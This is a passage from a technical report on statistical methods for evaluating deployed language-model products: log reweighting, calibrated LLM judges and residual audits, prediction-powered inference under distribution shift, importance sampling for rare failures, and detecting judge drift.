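| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The smoothed weights looked fine, but they ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, no better than guessing. Smoothing evens out the weights but adds no answers, and only 19% of the logged answers were typical of the larger model (last column). An answer counts as typical if it falls among the 90% least surprising under the new policy, so identical policies should score about 90%.

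Landesberg and Narayan calculate that limited coverage makes the standard errors at least 24 to 61 times larger for the three policies that really differed from the base. By their formula, however, the shortage of typical answers makes them only about 1.3 to 2.1 times larger. Most of the increase seems to come from the formula's other term, which measures how differently two policies spread their probability among the typical answers. The last column is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it explains only part of the increase.

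The probabilities were also unreliable, since the policy that differed only in its seed had a raw effective sample size of 26% when it should have had 100%. Landesberg and Narayan can't say how much each problem contributed. They recommend not relying on logs alone when fewer than 70% of the logged answers are typical of the new policy.

### Fresh answers and a calibrated judge

Generating new answers costs little compared with having experts grade them. Landesberg and Narayan therefore prefer to have every policy generate new answers to the prompts and an inexpensive judge, GPT-4.1 nano, score them. They also collect trusted labels for a sample of the base policy's answers, and use this sample to fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score and the answer's length.

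This put 94% of pairs of policies in the right order on average, across many sample sizes and labelling budgets. The judge's raw scores did nearly as well, at 91%, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the policy's true value 0% of the time. These intervals account only for chance, so they narrow as the judge grades more answers, while the judge's bias stays the same.

After calibration, the intervals were reliable only when they allowed for error in the fitted curve. Ordinary intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true value 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on many resampled versions of the data raised this to about 95%.

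The trusted labels in this study came from GPT-5, not from people. The results show that a cheap model can learn to predict an expensive one from the same company, and any preferences the two models share would not appear as errors. The ranking task was also fairly easy, since four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy. The interval results exclude that policy.

### Auditing the judge on a new system

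A curve fitted to the base policy's answers may be wrong for another policy, even if the prompts are identical. Landesberg and Narayan's audit checks this directly:

1. Draw a random sample of the new system's answers.
2. Get trusted labels for them.
3. For each answer, subtract the calibrated judge's prediction from the trusted label. The difference is the residual.
4. Test whether the mean residual is zero.

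The mean residual over all the new system's answers equals the error in the judge's average for that system, with the sign reversed. The audit thus estimates the judge's contribution to the bias *b* in the earlier bound on lost quality.

Three of the four new policies passed. The fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, had a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge overrated it by 31 points. It still came last, so the ranking was usable even though its score was not. In a separate experiment on short programs, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points.

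The number of labels an audit needs depends on how small a bias matters. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the residuals and the evaluator wants a 95% margin of ±*d*, then

*n* = (1.96 × *σ* / *d*)²

The table uses a standard deviation of 0.5, which corresponds to a judge with no predictive value and trusted labels split evenly between passes and fails.

| Labels | 95% margin for the mean residual |
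|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.14 |
| 96 | ±0.10 |
| 200 | ±0.07 |
| 384 | ±0.05 |

A better judge leaves smaller residuals, and halving their standard deviation cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. About 20 would usually reveal a 31-point error, but with 96 labels and a standard deviation of 0.5, an audit would miss a ten-point bias about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 196 labels. An evaluator who reports that a system passed the audit should therefore also give the margin of error.

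The errors can also cancel out. A judge that overrates half of the answers by 20 points and underrates the other half by 20 has a mean residual of zero. Its average score is right for that mix, but wrong for any customer who mostly gets one kind of answer. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking subgroups and different ranges of the judge's score separately.

The audit also has to use prompts from real customers. If the prompts come from the old reference data, the audit tests how the judge handles the new system's answers but not how it handles customers' different questions.

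When the calibration and test data match, this approach is much more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. On 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, its intervals were about nine times narrower. But when Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30%, the approach's estimates were 14 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were within a point of the true value.

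### Prediction-powered estimates when the inputs differ

Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Suppose short questions make up 80% of real traffic but 20% of the reference data. A judge overrates candidate A by 20 points on short questions and grades long ones correctly. On real traffic, the judge gives A a score of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%. Its average error in the reference data is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, so the basic correction gives 71%. Weighting each error by *w*(*x*), the ratio of that question type's share of real traffic to its share of the reference data, raises the correction to 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and gives the true figure, 59%.

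Zou, Witten and Williamson develop a general theory of this idea in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026), treating the labels that unlabelled cases lack as missing data. If a kind of case was rarely labelled, each labelled example of it counts for more. Their method can estimate performance for the labelled population, the unlabelled one or both together. The evaluator has to decide which population the score should describe, and for a product it will usually be the unlabelled one. They tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, not on language models.

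The human labels, the judge's labels and the real cases may come from three different sources. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, allow for this by giving each labelled source its own weights. They also predict the trusted label for each real case and correct those predictions using their weighted errors on the human-labelled data. For a fixed decision rule, the remaining bias depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in the predictions. If the weights are 10% too small throughout and the predictions are 10 points too high, the result is off by one point.

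This protects against poor estimates of the weights or the labels, but not against a change in the right answer. Shi and colleagues assume that a given case has the same chance of a positive label in the human-labelled source and in real use, and that each source covers the real cases. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena data from different periods, withholding the later outcomes during estimation.

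### Sampling for rare failures

To measure rare failures, an evaluator may deliberately use a sample that doesn't match real use. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random samples. Oversampling the cases that are likely to fail takes far fewer samples, and importance weights correct for the oversampling. If a kind of case is ten times as common in the sample as in the population, each failure of that kind counts as a tenth of a failure.

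Sampling more heavily from the kinds of questions a model gets wrong works well when failures cluster. Kim and colleagues used templates for school mathematics problems, with around 100,000 versions of each. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. The method starts with an even sample, identifies which names and numbers appear in the failures, draws those more often, and repeats. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many answers as random sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on a template.

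Those rates are still well above one in 100,000, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. They also knew every possible version of each problem, how common each version was, and its right answer. A company doesn't know any of this about its customers' next requests. Any kind of failure that the sampling never reaches still adds nothing to the estimated failure rate.

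Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, start from real traffic. They divide a batch of cases into groups, give each group labels in proportion to its size, and within each group favour the cases where the model seems least certain. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the mean squared error was about one-ninth of that from random sampling. On medical data, favouring uncertain cases without the groups was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups improved it. But on another set of digits the groups reduced the benefit, so the combination isn't always the best choice.

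A chatbot may not provide a useful measure of its own uncertainty, so evaluators often group its conversations by whether an automatic monitor flagged them. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and people check 200 from each group. If 100 of the 200 flagged conversations are real failures, the flagged group contains about 500 failures. If none of the 200 unflagged conversations is a failure, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 failures. The total is then between about 500 and 2,000, so the monitor may catch anywhere from a quarter of the failures to all of them.

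*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes this difficulty. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark and hoped to find 100 real violations in total. They had trouble finding that many, and their estimates of how many violations the monitor caught remained very uncertain.

Kaur points to tests that try hard to provoke failures too rare to sample. Suppose a procedure would get a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one attempt gets no harmful answer, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 answers, all harmless, if a dangerous model has a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one 0.05%. These figures are illustrative, and in practice someone would have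 to establish the 90% and 10% rates. A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough, because a procedure that succeeds equally often against acceptable ones gives no evidence when it fails.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Once a product is in use, a falling score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. Companies often use a judge model through another company's service, which can update the judge without notice.

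*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human labels, to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product or its users. The current judge regularly regrades some of these answers. The answers and labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. If scores on live traffic fall while this gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the product or its users.

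Li's method accounts for repeated checking. Many teams run a new statistical test on recent data every time a result arrives, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. In Li's experiments, this raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, a bettor who starts with one dollar and never borrows has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An alarm that goes off only at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the team checks.

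When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the alarm for the product. When both alarms go off, the method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm came first or followed within a set waiting period. With a waiting period of 300 items, this rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

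Whether the monitor detects a drop in quality also depends on how finely it divides the traffic. In one simulation where quality fell slightly on a single topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did.

An anchor set can't detect every problem with a judge. If the product starts giving persuasive wrong answers, an unchanged judge will grade the old anchors as well as ever but overrate the new answers. Only fresh trusted labels, as in the residual audit, would reveal that. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines a few such labels with many predicted ones to calculate a conservative lower limit on the current error rate. It raises an alarm only when that limit exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerated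 amount.

### What to report without labels from real use

Sometimes a company can't get any trusted labels from real use before it has to choose. It can still report bounds if it knows how much of the traffic its reference data leave out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides accuracy into the part that people have checked and the part they haven't:

accuracy = *p* × (accuracy of the checked part) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy of the rest)

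The same arithmetic applies when the reference data lack some kinds of case. Suppose 10% of customers send photographs, the reference data contain none, and the weighted scores of 59% and 69% hold for everyone else. Candidate A's overall accuracy is then between 53%, if it gets all the photographs wrong, and 63%, if it gets them all right. B's is between 62% and 72%.

An evaluator can also bound the true accuracy by assuming limits on the judge's errors, an approach related to the one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). If a judge passes 70% of answers, and the evaluator assumes a sensitivity of 85% to 95% and a specificity of 60% to 80%, the true accuracy lies between about 55% and 77%, a range that a single corrected figure would not show.

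A ranking is often easier to defend than levels. The ranges for A and B overlap slightly, but B is ahead unless A does more than 90 points better on photographs, which is hard to believe. Similarly, when a new system's scores fall outside the range on which they calibrated the judge, Landesberg and Narayan report only the ranking and bounds, not a level. But to defend a ranking, an evaluator also needs a reason to believe that the candidates' biases are similar. If photographs made up 60% of traffic, A would come out ahead by being only about seven points better on them, which a buyer could easily believe.

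In that case the company should make no claim about which system is better for its customers. It could still report that A answered 86% of the staff's questions correctly and B 81%, as long as it says the questions came from staff.
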